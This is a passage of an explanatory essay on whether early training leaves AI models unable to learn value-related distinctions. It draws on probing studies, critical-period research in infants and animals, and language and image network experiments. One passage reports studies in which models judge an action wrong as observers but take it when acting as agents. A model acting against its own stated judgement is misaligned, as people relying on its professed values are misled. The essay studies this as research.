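# Whether early training limits which concepts about human values an AI can learn later

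## What it means for a concept to become unlearnable

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its developers first train it for a long time on general text, then in much shorter stages that shape how it answers and what it refuses to do. They deliberately teach it values mostly in these later stages. This order matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because early training might leave a model unable to learn later some of the distinctions on which human values depend, such as the difference between a patient who consents to an operation and one who merely goes along with it. Biology offers a loose precedent. Infants grow worse at telling apart speech sounds that nobody around them uses, which psychologists call perceptual narrowing. Whether anything similar happens in AI models depends a good deal on what "unable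 to learn" means.

### The stages of training

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows roughly how training is divided between stages, because its developers published the full training process. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, where a token is a word or part of one. Midtraining followed, on 100 billion tokens of selected text that leaned towards mathematics, code and factual questions. Another 50 or 100 billion tokens then prepared the model for long documents. The remaining stages are called post-training: supervised fine-tuning on worked answers, preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. (Fine-tuning means any further training of a trained model on a smaller, targeted dataset.) The larger model took about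 56 days to train, including about 47 before post-training.

The boundaries between training phases are blurrier than their names suggest. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and examples of step-by-step reasoning in midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and fine-tuning, usually shorter than the first and longer than the second.

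Many researchers think a model gains nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training only brings out that knowledge. This view is called the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is right, a concept the model did not learn in pretraining could be hard to add later.

### Representations, directions and probes

Each layer of a language model turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers often thousands long. These numbers, called activations, are the model's representation of the text at that layer. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. For example, adding a certain vector to the one for "king" gives a result near the one for "queen". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the directions to sliders that the model sets higher or lower for each input.

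*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists concepts that models encode in shapes other than a single direction, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. It also describes work in which models encoded the relation between a country and its capital in a simple linear form but not the relation between a company and its chief executive, although they had learned both well. The linear form tended to appear when the paired names often occurred together in the training data. The lack of a linear direction for a concept is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't learned it.

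To look for a concept in a model, researchers freeze the model, record its activations on labelled examples, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from the activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that the result is easy to misread, because high accuracy may come from the probe rather than the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed this by giving each word a random label, which a probe can only memorise. A small neural network used as a probe reached 97.3% accuracy on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels. A linear probe reached 97.2% and 71.2%, so its accuracy on the real task is better evidence about the model's representation.

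Low probe accuracy can mislead too. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a network trained on Othello games. The experimenters first probed for black and white pieces, and those probes scored between 62% and 75%. Probes for "my piece" and "your piece" scored 99%, which showed that the network did represent the board and that the first probes had targeted the wrong concept. *Excess Separability* (2026) makes the general point that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly readable at that place in the network.

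### Four claims that the word runs together

Someone who calls a concept unlearnable could be making any of four claims, and each needs its own measurement.

| Claim about the concept | What to measure | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It is absent now | Probe accuracy on the frozen model | No better than a control task, at any layer, for several kinds of probe |
| The model can learn it only at higher cost | Examples, steps or added information needed for a fixed score | More than a comparison model needs |
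| The model can fit it but does not generalise | Out-of-distribution accuracy, on kinds of case that the training data lacked | High scores on familiar cases, poor ones on new cases |
| The model cannot learn it at any budget | Final score as data, steps and trainable weights increase | A plateau below the target, however large the budget |

It is hard to show that a concept is strictly absent from a language model. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that under standard training, a language model of the usual kind almost never gives two different prompts the same final vector. It also reports no collisions in about five billion pairwise comparisons of 100,000 prompts. So if a text contains the information that separates consent from compliance, that information is still somewhere in the activations, though it may not be in a usable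 form. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) measures usable information by how much a chosen family of readouts, such as all linear ones, can reduce uncertainty. By this measure, a representation may hold plenty of information about a concept but very little that a linear readout can extract.

Learning speed is the obvious measure of how hard a concept is to learn, but program length is a more general one. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. The program can use the model's weights without adding to its length, but it must contain any extra data or parameters it uses. On some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. Models straight out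 of pretraining could also do well, but getting their best performance typically took megabytes or gigabytes, while post-trained versions needed far less. The program length needed can therefore differ by several orders of magnitude between two checkpoints of one model, even though the task is learnable from both. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so a long one shows only that the experimenters found nothing shorter.

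Failure to generalise is easier to demonstrate, and ordinary fine-tuning can cause it. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared fine-tuning every weight of pretrained image models with training only a new readout on frozen features. Averaged over ten datasets, full fine-tuning gave higher accuracy on familiar kinds of image (85% against 83%) but lower accuracy on unfamiliar kinds (59% against 66%). Probes can also fail to generalise. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for the proficiency of language learners averaged 0.587 on a scale of agreement with human graders, but 0.379 on texts from a new collection, apparently because they had picked up on topic and language.

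Calling a concept "unlearnable" usually suggests that no amount of further training could teach it, which is rarely plausible if taken literally. Developers who can change every weight, with no limit on data or time, can overwrite the model and in effect start again. If a new network of the same design can learn the concept, only an unlucky starting point could stop the old one from learning it. The claim becomes interesting when developers must keep some layers frozen, use a particular training method, or work with a budget far smaller than that of pretraining. Even then, an experiment can show failure only up to the largest budget tried.

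### Consent and compliance in three numbers

Suppose a toy network receives three numbers, each 1 or 0, that describe a situation: whether a patient says yes, whether the matter is medical, and whether the patient understands the risks and is free to refuse. Informed consent is (1, 1, 1) and mere compliance is (1, 1, 0). If pretraining left a layer that passes on the first two numbers and gives the third zero weight, both situations come out of that layer as (1, 1).

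If this layer is then frozen and a readout is trained to output 1 for consent and 0 for compliance, the readout receives the same vector in both cases. However complex it is, it must give the same output for both. The total squared error is lowest when that output is 0.5, which gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. More examples or longer training cannot reduce the error below this.

Now training can change the layer as well. The readout starts by multiplying each of its two inputs by 0.25 and adding the results, so it answers 0.5 to both cases. Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error, in proportion to that weight's influence on the error. In the first step, the effects of the consent and compliance cases cancel exactly for the readout's weights and for the layer's weights on the first two numbers, so none of these change. The layer's two weights on the third number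 do change, because only the consent case has a 1 there. With a learning rate of 1, they go from 0 to 0.25. Consent becomes (1.25, 1.25) while compliance stays at (1, 1), so the answers are 0.625 and 0.5, and the error drops from 0.50 to 0.39. Further steps, if they are small enough, bring it to zero.

This works only because the third number varies across the fine-tuning examples. Kumar and colleagues show that in two-layer linear networks, every update to the layer is a combination of the training inputs, so the layer's response to any direction absent from those inputs doesn't change. If the third number had been 0 in every fine-tuning example, the dead weights would not have changed.

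The same small network can fail to generalise. Suppose it has a fourth input number for whether the patient signed a form, again with weights that start at zero, and that in the fine-tuning data every consenting patient signed and no compliant one did. The cases are now (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0). The third and fourth numbers always agree, so their weights receive identical updates. Training still reaches zero error, but a frightened patient who signed, (1, 1, 0, 1), and a well-informed one who agreed aloud, (1, 1, 1, 0), both score exactly 0.5.

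Nikolaou and colleagues found that real models do not produce exact collisions, so a more realistic layer would multiply the third number by 0.001 instead of zero. Consent then becomes (1.001, 1.001), and a readout on the frozen layer can separate it from (1, 1) with weights of 500 on each entry and a constant of −1,000. At the same learning rate, plain gradient descent on the readout needs roughly half a million times as many steps as it would if the multiplier were 1. Random variation of about 0.001 in the activations would also hide the difference. Such a concept is learnable in principle with more training, but an experimenter with an ordinary budget could easily report it as absent.

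### Representing a distinction and acting on it

A model might distinguish consent from compliance internally and still ignore the difference when it acts. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation, which a probe can detect, from using it. To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to alter the representation and check whether the output changes to match.

The gap also appears in behaviour. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gives a model the same dilemma in two forms, "Is it right to report?" and "Do you report?", and compares the answers. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) asks a model to judge a scenario as an observer, then records what it does as the agent in the same scenario. Models can call an action wrong as observers and then take it as agents. Citing earlier work by Reblitz-Richardson, *Principled Under Pressure* describes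 moral comprehension as a broad representation that forms in pretraining, and refusal as a thin control from post-training that uses only part of that representation.

*Rational, emotional, or both*, a study of psychopathy and moral decisions, cites evidence that psychopathic individuals may be able to tell right from wrong but lack the motivation to act on it. A model may likewise have a concept but no disposition to act on it, so bad conduct is weak evidence that early training left it unable to learn the concept. A missing disposition is a different fault and probably calls for a different remedy.

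### Whether concepts have to come before values

A missing concept may matter even if representing a value and caring about it are separate. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can align an AI system's values with human ones until the system shares the concepts people use to state those values. In its example, a child and an adult divide juice between a tall thin glass and a short wide one. The child has no concept of volume and thinks the taller glass holds more, so the two may fail to agree on a fair division even if both want one. People and AI systems can also use the same word for different concepts. For example, an image classifier that had apparently learned the label "wolf" was responding to snow in the background.

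*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) formalises part of the argument. It considers a machine that infers what a person wants by watching what she does. Alice prefers the bakery, but she can only reach it through a building she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food place. A machine that assumes she knows the building is unlocked concludes that she prefers fast food. The paper bounds the resulting loss by the gap between the true map and Alice's, times the largest reward, times γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. The last factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so a small conceptual mismatch can cause a large loss over a long horizon. In simulated mazes like this, a machine that inferred the person's understanding and preferences together got the preferences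 right where the simpler machine was confidently wrong. The judgements of 100 human participants were closer to the joint model's than to the simpler one's.

The maze result also supports the objection that a machine may not need to think in human concepts as long as it can model them. The successful machine represented the unlocked building throughout and inferred that Alice did not know about it, without ever adopting her concepts. People seem to manage in much the same way. Rane and colleagues concede that speakers often mean different things by "love" or "democracy", but think they can resolve the differences by talking.

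That weaker requirement seems to be the right one, but early training still matters. The machine in the maze chose from a list of possible ways of seeing the map, which included "does not notice the openings". If the list had left that out, the machine could not have learned it by watching Alice, however long it watched.

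## What people lose and keep after early experience, and whether networks do the same

In speech, perceptual narrowing happens within the first year of life. It differs from a critical period, a window in which a temporary deficit causes damage that later normal experience does not repair. The best-known critical period is in vision, where people recover much less of the lost ability than they do in the perception of speech or faces.

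### Consonants and monkey faces

Werker and Tees (1984), in *Cross-language speech perception*, tested infants from English-speaking homes on two pairs of consonants that English does not distinguish. The Hindi pair consists of two t-like sounds with the tongue in slightly different positions. The other pair, from Thompson, a Salish language of British Columbia, consists of two k-like sounds made at different points at the back of the mouth. A loudspeaker repeated one sound of a pair. When the sound changed to the other, a toy animal lit up, and the infants soon learned to turn towards it when they heard a change. To pass, an infant had to respond correctly to 8 changes out of 10. A failure counted only if the infant could pass on an easy English pair, "ba" and "da", both before and after it, so boredom or discomfort was an unlikely explanation.

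| Age | Passed on the Hindi pair | Passed on the Thompson pair |
|---|---|---|
| 6–8 months | 11 of 12 | 8 of 10 |
| 8–10 months | 8 of 12 | 8 of 14 |
| 10–12 months | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Among adults, all 5 native Thompson speakers passed on the Thompson pair, but only 3 of 10 English speakers did.

Another twelve of the oldest infants were excluded because they failed on "ba" and "da" (at that age they would rather go to the toy than look at it), which could have biased the result. Werker and Tees therefore followed six especially cooperative infants through all three ages. All six passed on both foreign pairs at 6 to 8 months, and none passed on either at 10 to 12 months. The study's weakest evidence is that hearing a language preserves the ability to tell its sounds apart. Only three infants of 11 to 12 months from Hindi- or Thompson-speaking homes completed that test, although all three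 passed. *Phonetic perceptual reorganization across the first year of life* (2024) reviews later replications and extensions to other populations and other kinds of speech sound.

*Is face processing species-specific during the first year of life?* (Pascalis, de Haan and Nelson, 2002) reported the same pattern for faces. Infants tend to look longer at something new, so the experimenters showed one face and then showed it again beside a new face of the same species. Six-month-olds could tell individual monkeys apart as well as individual people, but nine-month-olds and adults seemed able to tell only people apart.

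The result for adults may have been a false negative. In *Is Visual Perceptual Narrowing an Obligatory Developmental Process?*, Sorcinelli and Vouloumanos (2018) repeated the test on 24 adults with the original pictures. The adults looked at the new monkey face for an average of 2.29 seconds and at the familiar one for 1.87. The gap was wider for human faces, at 2.41 seconds against 1.74. Another 22 adults could also tell apart monkeys of a second species. Sorcinelli and Vouloumanos conclude that narrowing refines perception rather than removing an ability. A failed looking test, like a failed probe, shows only that one method did not detect the distinction.

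### How much exposure keeps a distinction alive

Very little exposure seems to be enough to prevent narrowing. In *Plasticity of Face Processing in Infancy* (2005), Pascalis, Scott and colleagues gave the parents of 18 six-month-olds pictures of six named monkeys. The parents showed the pictures for a minute or two a day for two weeks, then less often until the infants were nine months old. When these infants saw monkeys they had not seen before, they spent 55.8% of their looking time on the newer face. Thirteen nine-month-olds who had not been shown the pictures spent 49.8%, about chance. The difference is small, and the study did not establish how long the benefit lasts. *Perceptual Training Prevents the Emergence of the Other Race Effect during Infancy* reports a similar benefit for white infants whose parents showed them picture books of Chinese faces.

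Exposure can also reverse narrowing that is already under way. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, brought American nine-month-olds to a laboratory for twelve 25-minute sessions, in which Mandarin speakers read to and played with them. A control group had similar sessions in English. Afterwards, the ten infants who completed the Mandarin sessions scored 65.7% on a test of telling two Mandarin consonants apart, where guessing gives 50%, and the eleven controls scored 56.7%. The Mandarin group did about as well as infants in Taiwan who had heard the language all their lives.

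Other infants watched or listened to recordings of the same speakers and showed no learning. They heard about 50% more syllables, so too little speech was not the reason. Kuhl and colleagues credit social interaction for the difference, but the infants also paid much less attention to the recordings, and that alone might explain it.

Adults can recover some distinctions with deliberate practice. Japanese has a single category where English has r and l, and many Japanese adults struggle to hear the difference. In 1993, Lively, Logan and Pisoni trained Japanese listeners to hear it. The listeners improved whether they practised with one talker or several, but only those who practised with several could apply the skill to new voices. Intensive training can also remove adults' difficulty in telling apart faces of another race, according to studies that Pascalis and colleagues cite.

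### Deprivation in kittens and monkeys

Sight in a deprived eye is much harder to recover. Wiesel (1981), in *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment*, describes how he and David Hubel stitched one eye of young kittens shut, so that it received light but not shapes. After three months the kittens were blind in that eye, and most cells in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to handle signals from the eyes, responded only to the other one. Long closure in adult cats had no such effect. Hubel and Wiesel (1970), in *The period of susceptibility to the physiological effects of unilateral eye closure*, found that kittens become susceptible quite suddenly, near the start of their fourth week. *Fast Recovery of the Amblyopic Eye Acuity of Kittens following Brief Exposure* puts the peak of this susceptibility at four to five weeks and its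 end somewhere between four and eight months.

Wiesel and his colleagues found that closing a monkey's eye for a few days in the first six weeks of life changed the cortex substantially. In the second year, it took months of closure to cause any change, and in a six-year-old, eighteen months had no effect. One monkey had an eye shut from day 21 to day 30 and then lived with both eyes open for four years. It seemed blind in that eye at first, but its vision there slowly improved to between 20/80 and 20/100, compared with 20/40 in the other eye. Most of its cortical cells still did not respond to the eye, so its behaviour had recovered much more than its cortex.

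The experimenters also opened the closed eye and shut the good one. When they did this at three or six weeks of age, nearly all the cells switched to the newly opened eye, but at one year, even two and a half years of forced use had no effect.

Lack of input accounts for only part of this damage. A deprived eye apparently loses most when the other eye works and can take over its connections. In a normal monkey, the connections from the two eyes form alternating bands in the cortex, each about half a millimetre wide. After one eye closes, the open eye's bands spread into the closed eye's territory. Wiesel notes that closing both eyes, or raising an animal in the dark, affects the cortex less dramatically than closing one.

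Missing an early experience can have lasting effects even when no other experience obviously competes with it. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (2024) describes macaques that saw no faces in their first year, because their carers wore masks and room dividers hid the other monkeys. The macaques developed regions of visual cortex for hands, bodies and scenes but none for faces. They saw faces later, but their face regions never became as strong as those of other monkeys. A critical window is one of two explanations in the review.

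Even in vision, the damage is permanent only under ordinary conditions. In *Correction of amblyopia in cats and mice after the critical period*, Fong, Duffy and colleagues (2021) treated the impairment by silencing the good eye, reasoning that weak connections can strengthen once the strong eye stops sending signals. *Dark Rearing Promotes the Recovery of Visual Cortical Responses* reports that darkness restored the responses of cortical cells in cats with a deprived eye, but not the normal shape of the nerve fibres that carry signals to those cells. So the cortex can recover a function without recovering its original wiring, and an effective treatment may not resemble the experience the animal missed.

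### Adoptees and immigrants

International adoption is the nearest human equivalent to completely replacing one kind of input with another. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, cite a study of Korean-born adults whom French families had adopted as children. The adoptees did not recognise Korean at all, although some had lived there for up to eight years. By contrast, people who emigrate as adults do not usually forget their first language entirely.

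More sensitive tests do find traces of the first language. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which French-speaking adoptees from China, who no longer knew any Mandarin, showed brain activity closer to that of Mandarin speakers than of people who had only ever spoken French. Korean-born adoptees in Sweden and the Netherlands relearned Korean sound contrasts unusually fast. Psychologists use the term saving when people relearn forgotten material in less time than they first took to learn it. The benefit did not extend to grammar, where the adoptees in Sweden scored below other Swedish speakers on judging Korean sentences.

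Face perception stays flexible for longer. In a study that Pascalis and colleagues cite, Koreans who had moved to France as adults were still better at telling apart faces of their own race. Koreans adopted by French families between the ages of three and nine did as well as native French people on the same test.

The closest human evidence on values comes from a 2011 study in which Cheung, Chudek and Heine surveyed immigrants from Hong Kong in Vancouver. A longer stay went with stronger identification with Canadian culture only among those who had arrived young. This is a weak guide to whether a concept can become unlearnable, because the survey measured how far people identified with a culture, not whether they could understand or apply its moral distinctions. An immigrant may know what Canadians approve of without ever feeling Canadian. Someone who arrives at ten also goes to local schools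 and makes local friends, so age is not the only difference between early and late arrivals.

### Age or experience

Researchers disagree about why early experience matters so much. Some attribute it to maturation, because the developing brain prunes unused connections and insulates its nerve fibres on a timetable that is at least partly innate. Some linguists think children also have a specialised language-learning ability that adults lose. Other researchers attribute the effect to learning itself. Kuhl and colleagues propose that learning one language tunes the brain to it, which makes the brain process other languages less well. Neural network researchers call a similar idea entrenchment.

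Constantinescu and colleagues describe a version of entrenchment, which they trace to Ellis and Lambon Ralph, in which a network becomes hard to change because it has learned successfully. In older networks, each unit gave an output *a* between 0 and 1, and the size of each weight change was proportional to *a*(1 − *a*). An untrained unit tends to give outputs near 0.5, where this factor is 0.25. A trained unit tends to give outputs near 0 or 1, and at 0.99 the factor is about 0.01, so the same error changes its weights only about a twenty-fifth as much.

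Human data can hardly settle whether age or experience makes later learning harder, because children gain both together. The two are partly separate in deaf people who first encounter an accessible language in late childhood or afterwards, and Constantinescu and colleagues describe the evidence for a critical period in this group as strong. Entrenchment in a first language cannot explain their difficulty, because they had no earlier language. Maturation could explain it, and so could a lack of early language practice. Neural networks do not mature, so they are a useful test of whether experience alone is enough to cause such difficulty.

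### Speech models that lost a first language

Plantinga and colleagues simulated adoption with networks that turn recorded speech into text. Each model has 109 million weights, divided between a twelve-layer encoder that processes the sound and a six-layer decoder that produces the words. They trained models on German, French or English, using about 1,000 hours of speech per language, then switched them abruptly to a second language, in most experiments after about 8,400 updates to the weights. By then the models had basic proficiency, with the German ones getting 13.8% of words wrong and the French ones 34.2%. All the weights carried over to the second language. The experimenters never lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, so the training schedule did not imitate the brain's loss of plasticity with age.

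Models trained on German and then French quickly lost their German. The experimenters tested this by connecting the encoder, as it trained on French, to the old German decoder. Within 4,000 updates, accuracy at predicting the next piece of a word fell to 25.9%, about the same as on shuffled audio (25.4%). But the models reached 80% accuracy in French in 30% fewer updates than models that had started on French. With the same total number of updates, they finished at 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for the French-only models.

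The encoder retained some effects of its German training. Linear probes on the frozen layers identified German speech sounds more accurately in these models than in French-only ones. The advantage was largest in layers 1 to 4, smaller in layers 5 to 8 and absent in the rest. The experimenters also compared which recordings pairs of models represented as similar. The trace of German was again in layers 1 to 4, and it stopped fading after about 15,000 training updates on French. Some of this trace was not specific to German, presumably because English and German share many sounds. Models trained on English and then French showed a somewhat smaller trace, with overlapping margins of error.

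Retraining the models on German separated the two effects better. Models that had begun with German reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer updates than French-only models, and in 12.8% fewer than models that had begun with English. Most of the reduction therefore came from early exposure to German specifically.

To find which layers made relearning German faster, the experimenters exchanged blocks of layers between models that had once learned German and French-only models. They trained the joins on French for 2,000 updates, with nearly everything else frozen, and then taught both hybrids German. The gap in learning speed was smallest when the lowest layers had been exchanged. The paper's abstract says that the advantage disappeared, but its introduction says that the swap removed a significant fraction of it, which is the weaker and safer claim.

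Training longer on the first language did not reliably leave a stronger trace. On average across four language pairs, the trace peaked at roughly 5,000 to 6,700 updates on the first language and then shrank slightly, but it kept growing in models that switched from English to French.

Plantinga and colleagues attribute the pattern to the way later layers build on the features in the lowest ones. A large change at the bottom would disrupt everything above it, while a high-level category can change without disrupting much else. They describe the results as critical-period effects, but that stretches the term. Early training on German made German easier for the models to relearn and did not stop them from mastering French. The experiment shows that early learning can persist without being visible, but not that it interferes with later learning.

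### Text models that learned a second language late

Constantinescu and colleagues tested directly whether a late start makes a language harder for a language model to learn. They trained two kinds of small text model from scratch: GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and RoBERTa, which fills in missing ones. The first language was German or Finnish and the second was English, with 600 million tokens of each. Some models trained on both languages side by side from the start. Others trained on the first language for six passes through the data, then on English for six passes. If language models had a critical period like the human one, the models that started English late should have ended up worse at it.

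Late starters matched or slightly beat the models that had learned both languages together, at predicting English text and on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. Extending the training to 48 passes through each language also produced no sign of entrenchment.

Unlike human adults, the models also lost their first language. In a reversed experiment, with English first, they forgot nearly all their English after the switch, though models that kept seeing some English forgot none. In a smaller experiment with eleven first languages, the choice of language made little difference to how well the models learned English. One of the eleven was the programming language Java, which prepared models for English grammar better than most of the human languages.

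The experimenters then reduced plasticity on purpose. After the first language, they added a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

total loss = loss on the second language + λ Σ F<sub>i</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>i</sub>*)²

Here θ<sub>i</sub> is a weight, θ<sub>i</sub>* is its value at the end of first-language training, and F<sub>i</sub> estimates how much the model's first-language predictions depend on that weight. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. This method is called elastic weight consolidation. It was designed to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier learning when it trains on something new.

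With the penalty in place, the models kept part of their first language and learned English much worse, so both human effects appeared together. When the penalty was strong enough to preserve the first language fully, they could hardly learn English at all. Eight times as much training did not help, for a reason that can be seen in a network with a single weight, θ. Suppose the first language left the weight at 0, the second language's loss is (θ − 1)², and F is 1. If the penalty has strength λ, the total loss is lowest at θ = 1/(1 + λ). With no penalty, the weight goes to 1, which is perfect for the second language. With λ = 1 it stops at 0.5, and with λ = 9 it stops at 0.1, however long training continues. This is the strongest kind of unlearnability, because no amount of training can overcome it, but here it resulted from the penalty the experimenters had added.

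These results refute the claim that every successful learner develops a critical period, since one counterexample is enough. They only weakly support the view that humans need an innate mechanism to have one, as Constantinescu and colleagues acknowledge. Their models scored about 75% on BLiMP, compared with 89% for people, so a defender of entrenchment could argue that the models never learned a first language well enough for it to become entrenched. A more serious problem is that the learning rate fell during the first language and then returned to a high value for the second. This is standard practice in fine-tuning, but it may have restored plasticity that the models had been losing.

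### What carries over to pretraining

The speech and text experiments had more similar results than their conclusions suggest. In both, the models appeared to lose their first language and learned the second about as well as models trained on it from the start. Constantinescu and colleagues did not examine their models' internals or test how quickly the models could relearn the first language, so their results don't show whether similar traces of it survived.

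The idea of a learning window that closes with age does not apply to networks. A network's plasticity may fall, but developers control much of what lowers it, such as a low learning rate, frozen layers, or a penalty on departing from the earlier model, and they can reverse these choices. A model that fails to learn a moral distinction under such restrictions may learn it once developers lift them, although it may then forget more of what it knew.

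The speech models had a short first stage and a long second one, and the text models spent equal time on both. Real language models have a long first stage, pretraining, followed by much shorter ones. In Olmo 3, for example, midtraining used less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining. A late stage that is both short and restricted might fail where a long, unrestricted one succeeded.

Evidence from adoptees and speech models supports the idea that early learning lasts longest at the lowest levels. Adoptees, for example, keep an advantage in sounds but not in grammar. If this also holds for text models, it is mildly reassuring about concepts like consent, which a model has to assemble from several simpler pieces of information. According to Plantinga and colleagues' account, such high-level categories should be the easiest to revise, but this is still a prediction because they tested only speech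 sounds.

The language experiments also provide little evidence about competition, which caused much of the damage in kittens. Each experiment used clear, complete data for both languages, so neither signal was degraded while the network learned to rely on something else. Image networks first trained on blurred pictures are a closer match for the closed eye. Plantinga and colleagues cite work in which such networks never fully caught up, while networks first trained on upside-down pictures did.

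## Early deficits in image networks that later training does not repair

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) used blurred pictures to test whether a neural network could suffer something like a childhood cataract. If surgeons remove a cataract too late, the child's eye may stay weak permanently. Biologists usually attribute this to chemical changes that end a period of plasticity in the brain, but a neural network has no such chemistry.

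### Blur that lasts too long

The experimenters trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They blurred a photograph by shrinking it to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging it again, which keeps the object's rough shape and colours but loses fine detail.

Every network except the control first trained on blurred photographs for t<sub>0</sub> epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training set. All the networks, including the control, trained on the sharp originals for 160 epochs.

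Networks recovered from a short period of blur. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, they ended up with much more error than the control, up to three times as much. In a second version, the photographs were blurred for only 40 epochs, starting at a different point in each run. The damage was greatest when the blur began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly. Blur that began much later did little or no harm.

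### Upside-down pictures, swapped labels and noise

Other changes to the early data did no lasting damage. Networks first trained on upside-down photographs soon reached normal accuracy once the photographs were turned upright. So did networks first trained with permuted labels, where every photograph in one class carried the name of another, once the labels were corrected. Achille and colleagues call these high-level deficits. An upside-down photograph still contains edges and textures, and a network can adjust to the correct labels by changing its last layer.

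Replacing each photograph with random noise caused lasting damage, but less than blur did, even though noise contains no information about the photographs. Achille and colleagues suggest that blur is worse because it teaches the network, falsely, that pictures have no fine detail. They compare the weaker effect of noise to the milder effects of raising animals in the dark.

Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar idea more directly. They trained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 with some wrong labels or many missing photographs, then switched to the full, correct dataset. At the switch, they measured how useful the early features were by freezing them and training a linear readout on the correct data. Networks whose early features supported only about 30% accuracy recovered almost completely,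 but those whose features supported about 60% ended up clearly worse on new photographs. Igl and colleagues conclude that a network keeps old features, which they call legacy features, if they are useful enough, even when better ones are available.

This result is also evidence against a general loss of flexibility, because the networks with nearly useless features recovered despite training on bad data for just as long as the others.

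Igl and colleagues also found that some label changes do cause lasting harm. They gave each photograph a random wrong label and gradually corrected the labels over 1,000 epochs. After another 1,500 epochs with correct labels, the networks did almost as well as normal on the training photographs but noticeably worse on new ones. Random errors force the network to memorise each photograph's label, because photographs of the same class no longer share one, as they still do when the labels are permuted.

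A fresh network trained only on a damaged network's answers to the training photographs reached normal accuracy on new photographs. The fault was therefore in the damaged network's representations, and starting again with a fresh network removed it.

### Whether the damage is permanent

Achille and colleagues found a critical period both in a network for handwritten digits and in a ResNet, a design whose shortcut connections make the lower layers easier to train. Early deficits did more harm in deeper networks. Without weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, the critical period was short and sharp. More weight decay made it longer and less sharp. Switching to Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update using recent gradients, made little difference.

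The learning rate is a more plausible cause of the deficit. In the main experiment it started at 0.05 and fell by 3% per epoch, so after 60 blurred epochs it was 0.05 × 0.97<sup>60</sup>, or about 0.008. A network blurred for 60 epochs then trained on as many sharp photographs as the control, but at about a sixth of the control's learning rate throughout.

To test whether the falling learning rate caused the damage, Achille and colleagues repeated the experiment with a constant rate of 0.001. A critical period still appeared, though over a longer time, and they concluded that the falling rate was not the cause. But 0.001 is a fiftieth of the usual starting rate, so although the test shows that damage can occur without a falling rate, it does not show whether a high rate would have repaired the damage.

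In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, Pawlak (2025) reproduced in a ResNet the damage caused by early training on degraded photographs. Resetting the learning rate to its starting value when training switched to clear photographs almost closed the gap with a network that had never seen degraded ones. Smaller resets helped less, and a rate below the original schedule's widened the gap. Early training on only 1,000 clear photographs did more harm than training on degraded ones, but resetting the rate removed that harm entirely.

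Much of the damage that seemed permanent thus depended on a low learning rate in later training. Constantinescu and colleagues, who found no critical period in their language models, similarly reset the learning rate before training on the second language.

Pawlak's experiments also show that overall accuracy can stay high despite a deficit. When only some classes had degraded photographs early in training, the network later tended to misclassify photographs from other classes as belonging to those classes, but it was no more likely to confuse the other classes with one another. Pawlak says that resetting the learning rate helps less with deficits of this kind, but gives no figures for the comparison.

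### Fisher information

Achille and colleagues tried to explain the critical period by measuring how strongly a network's outputs depend on its weights. If a small change to a weight alters the outputs a lot, the network is relying on that connection. The standard measure is the Fisher information matrix:

F = E<sub>x</sub> E<sub>y∼p<sub>w</sub>(y|x)</sub> [∇<sub>w</sub> log p<sub>w</sub>(y|x) ∇<sub>w</sub> log p<sub>w</sub>(y|x)<sup>T</sup>]

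Here p<sub>w</sub>(y|x) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to label y for picture x. The gradient ∇<sub>w</sub> gives the rate at which the logarithm of that probability changes with each weight. The two E's are averages, one over the pictures and the other over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. A small change δ in the weights shifts the outputs by an amount proportional to δ<sup>T</sup>Fδ. The full matrix F is too large to compute for a real network, so the experimenters used its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the average squared length of the gradient.

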